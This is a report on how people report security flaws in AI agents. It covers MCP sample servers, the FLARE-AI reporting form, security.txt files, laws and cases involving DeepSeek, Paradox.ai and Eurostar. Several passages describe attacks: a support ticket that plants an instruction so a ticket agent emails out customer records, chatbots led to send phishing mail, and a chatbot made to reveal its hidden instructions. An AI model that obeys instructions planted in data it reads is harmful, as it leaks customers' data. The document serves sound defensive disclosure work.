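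Trend Micro reported the weakness on 11 June 2025. Anthropic had archived the code 13 days earlier and replied that it planned no patch because an archived demonstration was out of scope. But people had already copied the code more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an attack in which a stranger's support ticket plants an instruction in the database, and an agent that handles tickets later obeys it and emails out a file of customer records.

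Trend Micro acknowledges that Anthropic had labelled the code as a reference implementation not meant for production. If companies had to support every sample indefinitely, they would publish fewer. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the current sample servers describes them as educational examples and rules out vulnerability reports about them.

The argument for a patch is that developers build real products from samples, however the samples are labelled, and that the repair was easy. Security guides have recommended the standard fix for SQL injection for over a decade. But a patch to the original would have changed the copies only if their owners had noticed and applied it, so the 5,000 copies are a better argument for a public warning than for a patch. The danger is also smaller than that number suggests, because many people copy a project and never run it. Trend Micro thinks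 many of the copies are probably in production but doesn't give a count.

A similar bug in the sample server for Postgres, another database, turned out better for some users. According to Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), a researcher reported the bug in November 2024. A Datadog engineer who didn't know about that report sent Anthropic another, with a patch, on 1 April 2025. Eight days later the engineer also sent the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained a public copy of the server, and Zed released a fixed version the same day. Anthropic fixed its own repository on 29 May, 183 days after the first report, and archived the server. The version on npm, a package registry, was still vulnerable in August and had about 21,000 downloads a week.

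Zed had the advantage of a finished patch, and one case doesn't prove much. Still, by writing one more message, the engineer protected Zed's users seven weeks before the original had a fix.

If the volunteer who wrote the hotel-review server no longer maintains it, the travel company has to maintain its own copy or stop using the server. The reporter has no practical way to reach the server's other users except by publishing the vulnerability. Official MCP servers can have vulnerabilities too. Akamai reviewed about 300 of them and found vulnerabilities in those for three widely used database projects.

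### Twelve places to report a flaw

OX Security and Datadog have staff who can write to several parties, but the travel customer whose passport number was stolen has to fit reporting around a job. In *FLARE-AI*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Longpre and colleagues examined how much work it would take someone in that position to report a problem. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, coordinators, security researchers and universities.

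The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. The table gives some of them.

| Who receives the report | Required fields | Total fields | Can the reporter stay anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, security form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| Google, AI reward programme | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
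| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |

Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. A reporter would have to fill in at least 30 required fields (5 + 8 + 4 + 13), many with the same information, to report a flaw affecting models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ask CERT/CC for help.

Longer forms didn't always collect what recipients needed. Developers told the researchers they wanted to know the model's version, how the reporter had accessed it and from which country, because the same model behaves differently in different products. Most forms had only a field for the model's name or a blank text box. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

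Eight of the systems, including those of Anthropic and Google, had some arrangement for working with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A developer that shares a report helps its rivals, with no guarantee of anything in return. The reporter therefore has to tell each company, and many of the AI researchers Longpre's team spoke to didn't know which channels existed.

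### One report for several recipients

The form that Longpre and colleagues built, also called FLARE-AI, lets people write a report once and send it to several recipients. It opens with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The answers about harm and bad intent determine which later questions appear. Someone who reports a chatbot's bad medical advice, for example, doesn't have to describe an attacker. Anyone who answers yes about child abuse material gets directions to the proper authorities and can't submit the report through the form, because even sending the evidence may be a crime.

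Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The software then produces a report in JSON-LD, a format with labels that other programs can interpret, so recipients can load it directly into their tracking systems. The server keeps no copy by default. Reporters can download the file and handle it themselves, or choose recipients from dozens of AI developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators. The software suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, such as the developer of a model named in the report.

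The travel customer could probably complete the six fields, but she doesn't know which model the agent uses, so the software couldn't suggest its developer. A small travel company or a volunteer is also unlikely to be on the list of recipients. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through a supply chain, such as those an operator inherits from a supplier's model. For now, the form suits her less well than it suits a researcher who has found a jailbreak that works on several well-known models.

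At publication the researchers had not measured whether the form led to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. They had asked security researchers to use prototypes to report flaws they had found earlier, then fixed confusing terms and added missing options such as "unknown". Those sessions tested whether people who already wanted to report could use the form, but couldn't show whether it would lead to reports from people who would not otherwise have reported. The researchers also consulted mainly North American and European organisations.

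A tool that sends a report to ten places at once also creates a risk for recipients, because it can send a bad report as easily as a good one. Google has already paused part of a reward programme because of automated junk reports. Longpre and colleagues accept that people could abuse the feature unless someone controls access to it. The form also doesn't produce the filings that regulators require, so an operator with a legal duty to report an incident must file that report separately.

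### What a coordinator adds

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can bring suppliers together and help them agree on a publication date. Its longer form is worth filling in when many products share a weakness, when the reporter can't identify the responsible party, or when every party says the problem is someone else's. CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE, the nonprofit behind ATLAS, have begun to include AI vulnerabilities in this work, although Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less aware of them than software security experts were.

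Coordinators can't make anyone agree that a weakness is a vulnerability. A coordinator might have saved OX Security from filing some of its 30-odd reports, but it couldn't have ordered the protocol's maintainers to change the SDKs. It could have published OX's position and the maintainers' in one place, where the makers of affected products could see that no upstream fix was coming.

The leak at the travel company doesn't need a national coordinator unless the company ignores the report, because the company has most of the information a coordinator would have to ask for.

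### What the operator can take on

The travel company should accept reports about any part of its service, including the parts it bought or downloaded. If its staff trace the problem to the model, they should forward the report and keep the case open, because they can still limit what the model can access.

To pass reports upstream, the company needs a list of the agent's parts, their versions and where each supplier receives reports. Its staff should also confirm a problem before forwarding it, especially if a reporter used AI to find it. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, a sweep of more than 19,000 collections of MCP server code, only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that AI identified were exploitable. At that rate, an operator that forwarded everything would send the volunteer about 23 reports of unexploitable flaws for each exploitable one. To confirm a problem, staff can repeat the attack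 with an invented customer. Sending the supplier that example also avoids sharing the real passport number with another company.

Suppliers may want more time than the operator needs, so the travel company can leave the framework's weakness out of its first notice to customers and disclose it once the developer has a fix or the agreed period runs out.

A small firm could fairly object that all this is unpaid work on other people's software. It is, but the firm got that software cheaply or for nothing, and a fix upstream saves it from maintaining its own workaround. Another objection is that operators have a reason not to forward reports, since a report about the model may also reveal how carelessly they set up the agent. For that reason the policy should leave reporters free to contact suppliers themselves, and the operator should tell them where their report went. The travel company's reply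 could be this short:

"We have stopped the agent from emailing anyone except the customer. On Monday we told the framework's developer and the author of our review tool about the hidden text. The developer says this is expected behaviour, so we have added our own approval step. The tool's author hasn't replied. You are welcome to write to either of them at the addresses below."

That takes ten minutes to write if the suppliers have published an address for such reports.

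## What a security contact is, and who must publish one

A security contact is a published address, form or phone number for reporting security weaknesses. It only works if someone competent reads what arrives. CISA required US federal agencies to list a contact for each of their .gov domains, monitor the mailbox regularly, and staff it with people who can triage a report about any part of the domain.

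Most operators publish several other addresses, and a reporter can easily pick the wrong one. Take the salon customer who asked the booking agent about Thursday and got a stranger's phone number. She might write to any of these:

- Customer support looks after her own booking. Whoever answers may confirm that her appointment still stands and close the case.
- An abuse address takes complaints about people using the operator's systems to bother others, for example by sending spam. It would be the right place if the agent kept texting someone who had never been to a salon.
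- A privacy officer handles people's rights over their personal data, and the firm's duty to tell regulators about a leak. The officer needs to hear about the phone number but usually can't repair the agent.
- A bounty platform such as HackerOne can serve as the security contact, though a customer who has to fill in a form written for hackers may give up.

### How security.txt works

Many organisations read mail sent to "security@" their domain, so people reporting vulnerabilities often try that address first. But they can't learn the organisation's reporting rules from the address alone. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Foudil and Shafranovich, proposes a small text file, security.txt, that gives both the contact and the rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the specification as RFC 9116 in 2022.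 The RFC is informational, so it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the file.

The file sits in the "/.well-known/" folder on the organisation's website, where people and programs can find it without searching. The server must deliver it as plain text over an encrypted connection. A file covers only the domain it sits on, not its subdomains, so a firm that runs its website on one domain and its agent on a subdomain should put a file on both. A file may also cover the organisation's products and services.

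The specification defines eight fields and requires only two, Contact and Expires. The last column shows what Anthropic had in its file in June 2026.

| Field | What it gives | Anthropic's file |
|---|---|---|
| Contact (required) | An email address, phone number or web page for reports. An organisation can list several, with the preferred one first | A report form on HackerOne |
| Expires (required) | The date after which nobody should rely on the file, ideally less than a year ahead | 31 December 2026 |
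| Policy | A link to the disclosure policy | Its disclosure policy |
| Canonical | The address or addresses where the file belongs | Its main domain, without the "www" |
| Preferred-Languages | The languages the organisation can read. If the field is missing, reporters may assume English | English |
| Encryption | A link to a key for encrypting reports | None |
| Acknowledgments | A link to a page that thanks reporters | None |
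| Hiring | A link to security jobs | Its careers page |

Anthropic doesn't need the Encryption field, because a web form already encrypts what people type into it. Its Canonical line has a small mistake. It leaves out the "www" in the address from which the company serves the file. Foudil and Shafranovich advise against trusting a file fetched from an address that its Canonical lines don't list. A person would see that both addresses belong to Anthropic, but a program that applied the rule strictly would reject the file. Adding a second Canonical line with the "www" address would fix this.

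Foudil and Shafranovich also recommend signing the file. The organisation signs the text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the text since. The signature helps against an intruder who takes over the website and redirects reports, but only if the reporter got the public key from somewhere the intruder doesn't control. Anthropic doesn't sign its file.

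Foudil and Shafranovich designed the security.txt file for reporting vulnerabilities and advise against relying on it to report a break-in. Someone who thinks criminals already control a website should confirm the contact another way, such as by calling a phone number from an old invoice, because the criminals could have changed the file.

Permission to test a service doesn't depend on whether its operator publishes the file. An operator that wants testers has to say so in its disclosure policy, which is the main reason to fill in the Policy field.

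### A file for the booking firm

The three people who run the salon booking agent could publish this:

```
# For problems with our booking agent or website.
# A person reads this address. We can't pay for reports.
Contact: mailto:security@salonbooking.example
Expires: 2027-06-01T09:00:00Z
Policy: https://salonbooking.example/security
Preferred-Languages: en
```

The first two lines are comments, which programs skip. NetworkLessons, a site that teaches computer networking, uses comments to say that it pays no bounty and to list the kinds of reports it will delete. The specification requires the "mailto:" before the email address.

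The firm has left out the Canonical line because it adds little to an unsigned file, and a mistake in it could make careful readers distrust the rest. Leaving out an encryption key is more debatable. Foudil and Shafranovich recommend encrypting reports sent by email, but a firm this small could lose the key and be unable to read the reports it receives. A web form would protect reports without a key, and the firm could later list the form above the email address.

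The file expires in six months, so somebody has to renew it twice a year. That is a good time to send a test message and check that it reaches both people who should get it.

Most customers meet the agent on their salon's website, where they book, rather than on the firm's own domain. A customer would look for the security.txt file there, but a salon with four chairs is unlikely to have written one. The booking firm could supply it. *The Swiss security.txt Landscape* (daniiiol, 2026) reports that 880 of Switzerland's 2,110 municipalities have a security.txt file, and that in most cases the company running the municipality's website provided it. Each salon owner would have to agree, since the file would also send the booking firm any reports about the rest of the salon's site. Listing the salon's web host as a second contact would help get those reports to the right place.

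### Contact fields in agent formats

A software client may never load the operator's website. It gets its information about an agent from a machine-readable description, so that description would be a natural place for a security contact, but none of the four main formats has a field for one.

| Format | What it describes | What it gives about the operator | Security contact field |
|---|---|---|---|
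| A2A agent card, version 1.0 | An agent, to other agents | Organisation name and website, which the operator can omit | No |
| MCP registry entry and server card | A tool server, to the agents that might use it | Website and code repository, both optional | No |
| Web Bot Auth signature agent card (draft) | A bot, to the websites it visits | Identity and purpose, and probably a general contact | None confirmed |
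| agents.txt (draft) | What agents may do on a website | Site name and address, and an optional email address for questions about agents | No |

A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, lets agents from different organisations send each other messages and tasks. According to specification.website's *A2A Agent Cards*, it reached version 1.0 in March 2026. The agent card fields listed in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* include "security schemes" and "security requirements", which tell a client how to log in. A hurried reader could mistake them for security contact details.

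The MCP registry is a public catalogue of MCP servers. The MCP project is also testing server cards, which operators would publish on their own domains. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)* describes the two formats as nearly identical, except that registry entries add details of installable software. An operator can attach up to four kilobytes of its own data to a registry entry, enough for a contact email address. But developers of client software have no reason to make it check there for a contact, and published entries can't be edited, so the operator must publish a new version to correct a dead address.

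Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for bots to prove to a website who sent them. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), of Cloudflare and Amazon, define the card that goes with it in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*. They take its fields from an existing list that programs use to register with login services. That list includes "contacts", meaning ways to reach the people responsible for a program, so a card can presumably carry an address for them, though they may not handle security reports. Guerreiro and colleagues were still revising the draft in October 2026.

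In *AGENTS.TXT*, Cardillo (2026) deliberately leaves vulnerability reports to security.txt. The draft's optional contact is for "agent-related inquiries", such as a developer asking for a higher rate limit. The draft is one person's proposal and will expire on 14 December 2026 unless there is a new version.

For now, a client has to find a domain in the agent's card and look for security.txt there. An A2A card always contains the address where the agent takes requests and may also contain the provider's website, which can be on a different domain. If a furniture shop rents space for its agent from a hosting company, the file on the hosting company's domain would direct a reporter to the host rather than the shop. The shop may not be able to add its own file, since Foudil and Shafranovich advise hosts to reserve the file's location so that no customer can take it over. A host can avoid the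 problem by giving each customer a subdomain, where the customer's own file would apply. An operator should publish the file on every domain that appears in its card.

An optional field linking to the operator's security.txt file would make this simpler. A link is better than an address because the operator then has only one place to update.

### How many websites have the file

Few websites publish a security.txt file, and the proportion has barely changed in years. Poteat and Li (2021), in *Who You Gonna Call?*, checked the 100,000 most popular websites every week for most of the period from January 2020 to April 2021, when the format was still a proposal. About 1% had the file. Among the top 100 sites, 11% to 16% did, perhaps because bigger companies have security staff to read the reports. About 5% of the sites that had ever published the file later removed it while staying online.

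The newest count is in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026), based on a 13 June 2026 crawl of a list of the million most popular sites. Of the 819,002 sites that responded, 9,927 (1.2%) had a valid file. That was about 10% more than in 2022.

The monitoring company URIports has found faster growth. Its *Security.txt Adoption and Frequent Implementation Mistakes* counted 6,816 files among the top million domains in April 2024, and its *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025) counted 12,510 about a year later. These figures are hard to reconcile with Helme's, which imply about 9,000 valid files in 2022, more than URIports found two years later, valid or not. The two probably used different lists of sites and different tests of what counts as a file. I put more weight on the slow growth because Helme's comparison covers a longer period. Either way, roughly 99 in 100 popular sites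 have no valid file.

A company without a security.txt file may still have a security contact. this week in security's *Dozens of America's largest companies have no simple way to report security* found no security.txt file at 73 of the Fortune 100, the American companies with the highest revenue. But 65 of the 100 had a disclosure policy or a bounty programme, though it often took a search engine to find it. Thirty had no clear way to report a flaw. That is close to the 36% that Piao and colleagues found among AI vendors, so AI companies seem to be about as hard to reach as large companies in general.

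Searching for a security contact by hand is tolerable for one report, but some people have to contact dozens of companies about the same flaw. Hartwork's *Most IT companies fail to serve security.txt for RFC 9116 in 2025* (2025) describes one such attempt. The author keeps a public list of companies that build libexpat, a software component, into their hardware, and tried to email them about a security issue in 2024. The right contacts were hard to find, and the author eventually gave up on one company. The next year, the author checked 50 of the companies and found that 39 had no security.txt file.

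Adoption can rise quickly, as it did among large German companies. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig) tracked the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index. Half had adopted some form of coordinated disclosure in 2023, and more than 90% had by January 2025. The companies added 25 security.txt files in that time. Companies that answered the researchers' questions named the EU's new security laws as one reason, although Germany had not yet passed its version of one of them. Only a fifth of the companies answered, so this is weak evidence about motives, but the timing is consistent with it.

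### Expired files and dead addresses

Foudil and Shafranovich say that an out-of-date file may be worse than no file, because a report could go to an address the organisation no longer controls, and a stranger would learn about the vulnerability while the organisation wouldn't. They made the expiry date compulsory for this reason.

Many publishers omit the expiry date or set it badly. Only 1.7% of the domains in Poteat and Li's study gave one. By 2025 most did, but URIports still found no date in 45% of files and a date already in the past in another 13%. One file in five had a date too far ahead to be useful. In all, 44% of the files met the specification, up from 19% a year earlier.

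Some of the other faults are easy to make:

- In 26% of files the Canonical line didn't match the file's real address, which is the mistake in Anthropic's file.
- One file in ten used the spelling "Acknowledgements". The specification uses the American "Acknowledgments" and tells readers to ignore fields they don't recognise, so a British firm that follows its own dictionary loses the line.
- Over a third of the domains that gave an email address in Poteat and Li's study left out the "mailto:" prefix.
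- About 11% of files carried a signature, and URIports could confirm only half of those against a key listed in the file.

None of these surveys tested whether anyone answers mail sent to the listed addresses. A crawler can check that an address has the right form, but not whether the person who read its mail has left the company. CISA reserves the right to email federal agencies' security contacts and ask for a reply. A private operator can run the same test on itself, ideally from an outside account, since a spam filter may be more likely to block a stranger's message quoting attack code than mail from a colleague.

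### What the law requires

Four sets of rules could require an agent operator to publish a security contact or a disclosure policy. Each reaches only some operators.

The 2020 US directive gave federal civilian agencies 30 days to list their security contacts and 180 days to publish a disclosure policy. The policy must cover any internet-facing service that an agency launches after that, so an agency that puts an AI agent on its public website has to accept reports about it. The directive excludes national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. It does not apply to private companies, including those that sell AI agents to the agencies.

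The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU, and its duties start in stages. The first, which took effect on 11 September 2026, requires manufacturers to warn of exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. According to *Policy Pulse*, they must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. All three reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the public doesn't see them.

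From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must have a coordinated disclosure policy and provide an address for vulnerability reports. It must also give users a single point of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools, so a chatbot alone isn't enough. For the 15 months before that date, a manufacturer must tell the authorities about an exploited vulnerability within a day but needn't give anyone a way to report one to the manufacturer.

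A purely hosted agent probably falls outside the act, which covers "products with digital elements". A service that customers reach through a browser, with nothing to install, generally isn't one. That changes if the operator also supplies software. If the booking firm offers salon staff a phone app, the app is a product, and the act also covers any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the app needs to do its job. If staff use the app to talk to the agent, the agent's servers are therefore very likely covered too. A company that sells a downloadable agent framework or MCP server is also a manufacturer. The volunteer who gave away the hotel-review server isn't, as long as they did not do so as part of a business.

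NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important organisations, is more relevant to hosted services. Each member state turns it into its own law. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health, banking and cloud computing. Article 21 requires them to manage security risks, including by handling and disclosing vulnerabilities. Neef and colleagues say this may oblige companies to set up reporting channels. The Dutch version covers organisations with at least 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. It took effect on 15 August 2026, without a grace period for most organisations. Whether a company that sells a hosted agent counts as a cloud provider will depend on how the service works and how the national regulator interprets the definition.

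The last is EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI. It grew out of a British government code of practice and requires both the developers of AI systems and the organisations that operate them to publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy. This is the only one of the four written for AI, and it fits agent operators best, but it is voluntary. It binds a firm only if the firm claims to meet it or a customer writes it into a contract.

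The July 2026 guide from CISA and its partners, which recommends security.txt by name, is voluntary too.

| Operator | Do these rules require a public way to report vulnerabilities? |
|---|---|
| A US federal civilian agency with an agent on its website | Yes |
| A company selling an agent app or framework that EU customers install | Yes, from 11 December 2027 |
| A company with 200 staff that sells a hosted agent in the EU | Probably, if it belongs to a NIS2 sector |
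| A firm whose customer contract requires the ETSI standard | Yes, under the contract |
| The salon booking firm, if it has no app | No |
| A company that sells a hosted agent only to private customers in the United States | No |
| A volunteer who publishes a free MCP server | No |

Rules for particular products can also require a security contact. Britain, for example, requires makers of consumer smart devices to publish one, which would cover a smart speaker with an agent inside. But most small firms that run an agent on their own servers, and many large ones outside the EU, have no legal duty to tell the public where to report a flaw. Data protection law may require them to notify a regulator after a leak of personal data, but a customer who notices the leak still has to find out where to report it.

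## Whether to publish a security contact before anything goes wrong

The law doesn't require the salon booking firm to publish a security contact, so the firm has to decide whether one is worth the trouble. The argument for publishing one in advance has four premises:

1. Outsiders find some flaws before the operator does.
2. Without a contact, they report late, go public or give up.
3. An address that the operator sets up during an incident comes too late, and reporters can't tell it from a fake.
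4. Publishing an address costs little.

### What outsiders find

Inti De Ceukelaire, of the bounty platform Intigriti, earned more than $50,000 in bounties by testing companies' customer-service chatbots over a few weekends without an automated scanner, according to Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* One weakness was in a common feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat. De Ceukelaire got some chatbots to send what amounted to a phishing email to someone else from the company's own address.

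Outsiders also find flaws in the software that operators build on. Early in 2025, testers at Deutsche Telekom found that they could take over a system running Rasa, a product for building chatbots. According to Deutsche Telekom's *The chatbot as exploit*, the testers sent Rasa a demonstration, discussed possible fixes and checked the patch before Rasa released it.

These cases don't show what share of flaws outsiders find, because companies rarely publish what their own staff find. But the argument holds as long as outsiders find some, and an operator can't know in advance which ones they will find.

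### Three reports from 2025

In January 2025 researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz examined the public systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose new model was in the news. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys.

Wiz's researchers didn't know whom to tell about DeepSeek's exposed database. Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security* reports that they eventually wrote to every email address and LinkedIn profile they could find, and that DeepSeek closed the database within 30 minutes. CTech quotes Wiz as saying it took "less than an hour". According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, DeepSeek never replied. Wiz hasn't published a timeline, so its search for a contact could have taken an hour or several days.

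The second case involved Paradox.ai, whose chatbot Olivia screens job applicants for about 90% of McDonald's franchisees. The security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe it in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh (an IDOR is a missing check on whose records a user may open). They tried a prompt injection on Olivia, which failed. They then logged in to the staff side with "123456" as both username and password, and found that they could open any applicant's record, more than 64 million in all.

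Carroll and Curry found no public address for reports. They write that Paradox.ai's security page had only assurances that they needn't worry about security, so they "had to resort to emailing random people". They reported the flaws to Paradox.ai and McDonald's at 5:46 pm on 30 June 2025. McDonald's replied 38 minutes later and asked for technical details. The password stopped working an hour and 45 minutes after the report. The next evening, after a reminder, Paradox.ai confirmed that it had fixed the flaws.

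McDonald's said the researchers viewed only five records, according to Communications of the ACM. Paradox.ai called the lapse an isolated incident, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported other recent breaches involving its employees in Vietnam.

The train operator Eurostar had a published disclosure policy and an email address for reports. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found four weaknesses in Eurostar's website chatbot, one of which let Donald get past its content rules and make it reveal its hidden instructions. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that Pen Test Partners wrote to the published address on 11 and 18 June 2025 and received no reply.

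According to Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, the firm's managing partner, Ken Munro, messaged Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn on 7 July and got a reply about a week later. Eurostar told the testers to use its disclosure programme, which they had already done. As of 31 July, it had no record of their report. Eurostar had outsourced the programme and opened a new reporting page in the meantime, and had lost the report in the move.

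When Munro asked for confirmation that the report had arrived, Eurostar's head of security replied that some people would see this as blackmail, according to Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk*. The company later acknowledged that it had overlooked the original email (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

| | DeepSeek | Paradox.ai | Eurostar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published contact | None that Wiz could find | None | Email address and policy |
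| Date of report | January 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| First reply | Never | 38 minutes, from McDonald's | About 5 weeks, through LinkedIn |
| Fix | Within an hour of the mass email | Confirmed after 28½ hours | Date unknown, but before Pen Test Partners published on 22 December, 194 days after the report |

Eurostar, the only one of the three companies with a published contact, was the slowest by far. That doesn't fit the argument for publishing one, but three cases can't show that a contact slows a company's response. The flaws at DeepSeek and Paradox.ai were obvious emergencies, whereas Eurostar said its chatbot had no access to other systems and no sensitive customer data was at risk. A developer of Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI systems, argues in mldangelo.pages.dev's *eurostar chatbot analysis* that most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities. A company has less reason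 to hurry over a report like that, though it can still answer it.

### Reporters who get through anyway

One objection to the second premise is that a determined reporter will reach the company whether or not it publishes an address. The DeepSeek and Paradox.ai cases could both support this. Carroll, Curry and Wiz's researchers all reached the companies, which fixed the flaws within about a day of hearing from them.

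These researchers find flaws for a living or for their reputation, and they had found something that would make headlines. The salon customer who got a stranger's phone number has no such reason to keep trying. People rarely write about giving up after two unanswered emails, so the published cases come almost entirely from people who got through. The maintainer of the libexpat list, who wanted to warn companies about a flaw in 2024, did eventually give up on one.

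Reaching a company this way also risks a leak, which the fix times don't reflect. Wiz sent its findings to everyone it could find at DeepSeek, and any of them could have forwarded the message while the database was still open. Carroll and Curry seem to have withheld the details at first, since McDonald's had to ask for them. This limits the danger of a leak but gives the recipient less reason to believe the message.

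### Experiments with website owners

Before anyone ran AI agents, researchers had measured how well strangers can reach the people who run websites. They studied notification, in which a finder scans the internet for systems with a particular weakness and writes to whoever runs them. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) notes that finding the right contacts is even harder in notification than in ordinary disclosure, because there are so many parties to tell.

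Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran one of the first large tests, described in *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016). They collected 44,790 vulnerable websites. Most ran an old version of WordPress, the publishing software, and 925 were popular sites with a flaw of their own that let attackers run code in a visitor's browser. The researchers divided the sites at random into five equal groups. For one group they wrote to standard addresses such as security@ and info@, for another to the owner listed in the public register of domain names (WHOIS), for a third to the site's hosting company, and for a fourth to national response teams and other coordinators. They told nobody about the fifth group until the experiment was over.

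After a month, 25% to 27% of the WordPress sites in the notified groups were no longer vulnerable, compared with 23% in the control group. WordPress owners update their sites anyway, so the messages made little difference. The popular sites are a better comparison for an AI agent, because their owners probably hadn't heard of the flaw and had no ready-made update. Among the popular sites, 9% to 17% of those notified fixed the flaw, compared with 2% of the control group.

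Only 2,064 of 35,832 reports (5.8%) demonstrably reached someone, but owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40% of the time. On the second day, one hosting company threatened to sue the researchers' university unless they stopped checking sites on its network.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues studied similar messages to the operators of network services in *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016). Both teams concluded that reaching the right person was a major obstacle and that many people who read a report still did nothing. Li and colleagues also found that a second round of messages didn't help.

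In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues then studied why so many messages failed. Over six weeks, they tested six styles of email, with two reminders and a control group, on more than 24,000 sites that either ran vulnerable WordPress files or had left a private source code repository open to the public. Notification had a clear effect on the open repositories, with about 24% closed among notified owners and 13% in the control group. For WordPress, the figures were about 17% and 14%.

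In the first round, 85% of the emails to security@ addresses and 62% of those to info@ addresses bounced. The researchers put a tracking image in some messages to see who opened them. For the sites with open code stores, at least 16% of the messages to registered domain owners were opened, but only 1.7% of those to security@. Many registrars have since hidden owners' addresses for privacy reasons, so emailing owners, which worked best in 2017, is harder today. Spam filters were also an obstacle, and recipients whose mail went through Google opened the message about a quarter as often as those with smaller providers.

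Of the few owners of open code stores who looked at the full report, between 73% and 81% fixed the problem, depending on the style of email. These may have been the more careful owners, so better delivery alone might not get everyone to that level. The researchers also tried phone calls, letters, web forms and social media on some of the sites that hadn't responded, and found no more promising channel. This is fair evidence that even determined reporters don't always get through.

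Cetin, Ganán and colleagues, in *Make notifications great again*, list the main ways a notification goes wrong. The finder may pick the wrong recipient, and the right recipient may overlook, misunderstand or distrust the message. A published contact keeps the finder from picking the wrong recipient, if the address works. It should also reduce distrust, because whoever reads that inbox expects security messages from strangers.

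None of these experiments compared operators that publish a security contact with operators that don't. Their messages were also automated and went to thousands of people, so they looked more like spam than a personal letter does. The experiments are good evidence that guessing an address usually fails, but only indirect evidence that publishing one works.

### Waiting until there is an incident

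An operator often learns that it has a problem from the report itself, so it can't count on setting up an address when it needs one. DeepSeek presumably didn't know that its database was open, so the exposure wouldn't have prompted it to publish an address before someone reported it.

An operator that already knows about an incident can still publish a contact address within minutes, and more reports may follow the first. Reporters can reasonably trust a new address on a company's usual website unless they suspect that intruders control the site. If they do, an address that was public for a year beforehand is much easier to check, because old copies of the page and other people's records will show it. Publishing early helps a small firm more than a famous one, because fewer people know what its website normally looks like. Most salon customers, for example, have never visited the website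 of the firm that handles the salon's bookings.

Changing the address during an open case is risky too. Eurostar's *Responsible Disclosure* page now sends reporters to a separate site. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes Donald wondering how many other disclosures the company had lost in the change. An operator that moves its inbox should forward mail from the old address for at least a year and transfer open cases by hand before it switches.

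### Worthless reports

Publishing an address takes a few minutes. Most of the work comes later, in reading the reports, and AI tools have made it easy to write one that sounds expert but describes no real vulnerability. A report that takes minutes to generate may take hours to disprove, which is hardest on volunteers. Google and the developers of curl have already cut back their bug bounties.

Both decisions were about programmes that pay, but an operator can stop paying and still read reports. Intel used to pay up to $100,000 for a vulnerability. In September 2026 it removed the payments but left its programme page up with a "No bounty" label, according to *Intel ends paid bug bounties* (Cimpanu, 2026). The booking firm doesn't pay either, though some senders will still hope for a small payment or public credit.

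An operator of a hosted agent can also check reports with less work than curl's developers can. Checking a claim about curl may require reading the code to work out whether the described failure is possible. If the booking firm's logs show that the reported conversation was an ordinary one about a haircut, staff can close the report in a couple of minutes. Reports without a conversation number need more care, because a customer who noticed something odd may not have kept the number. Staff should ask these reporters one question before closing the case.

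### An inbox that nobody reads

Eurostar's case supports a more serious objection, that publishing an address nobody reads is worse than publishing none. Pen Test Partners waited 26 days before trying LinkedIn, because they had followed the company's instructions and expected an answer. If Eurostar had not published an address, the researchers might have written to the head of security on the first day.

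An operator shouldn't publish nothing just because the objection is right about unread inboxes, since it can prevent most of the harm with little effort. It should have two people receive the mail, test the address, and give reporters a second route, such as a phone number, with a line saying when to use it: "If you hear nothing in five working days, call us." With that line on the page, Pen Test Partners could have called on 18 June instead of sending a second email to the same address.

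An automatic acknowledgement confirms that a message arrived but not that anyone opened it, and it may lead the reporter to wait longer.

### Being told

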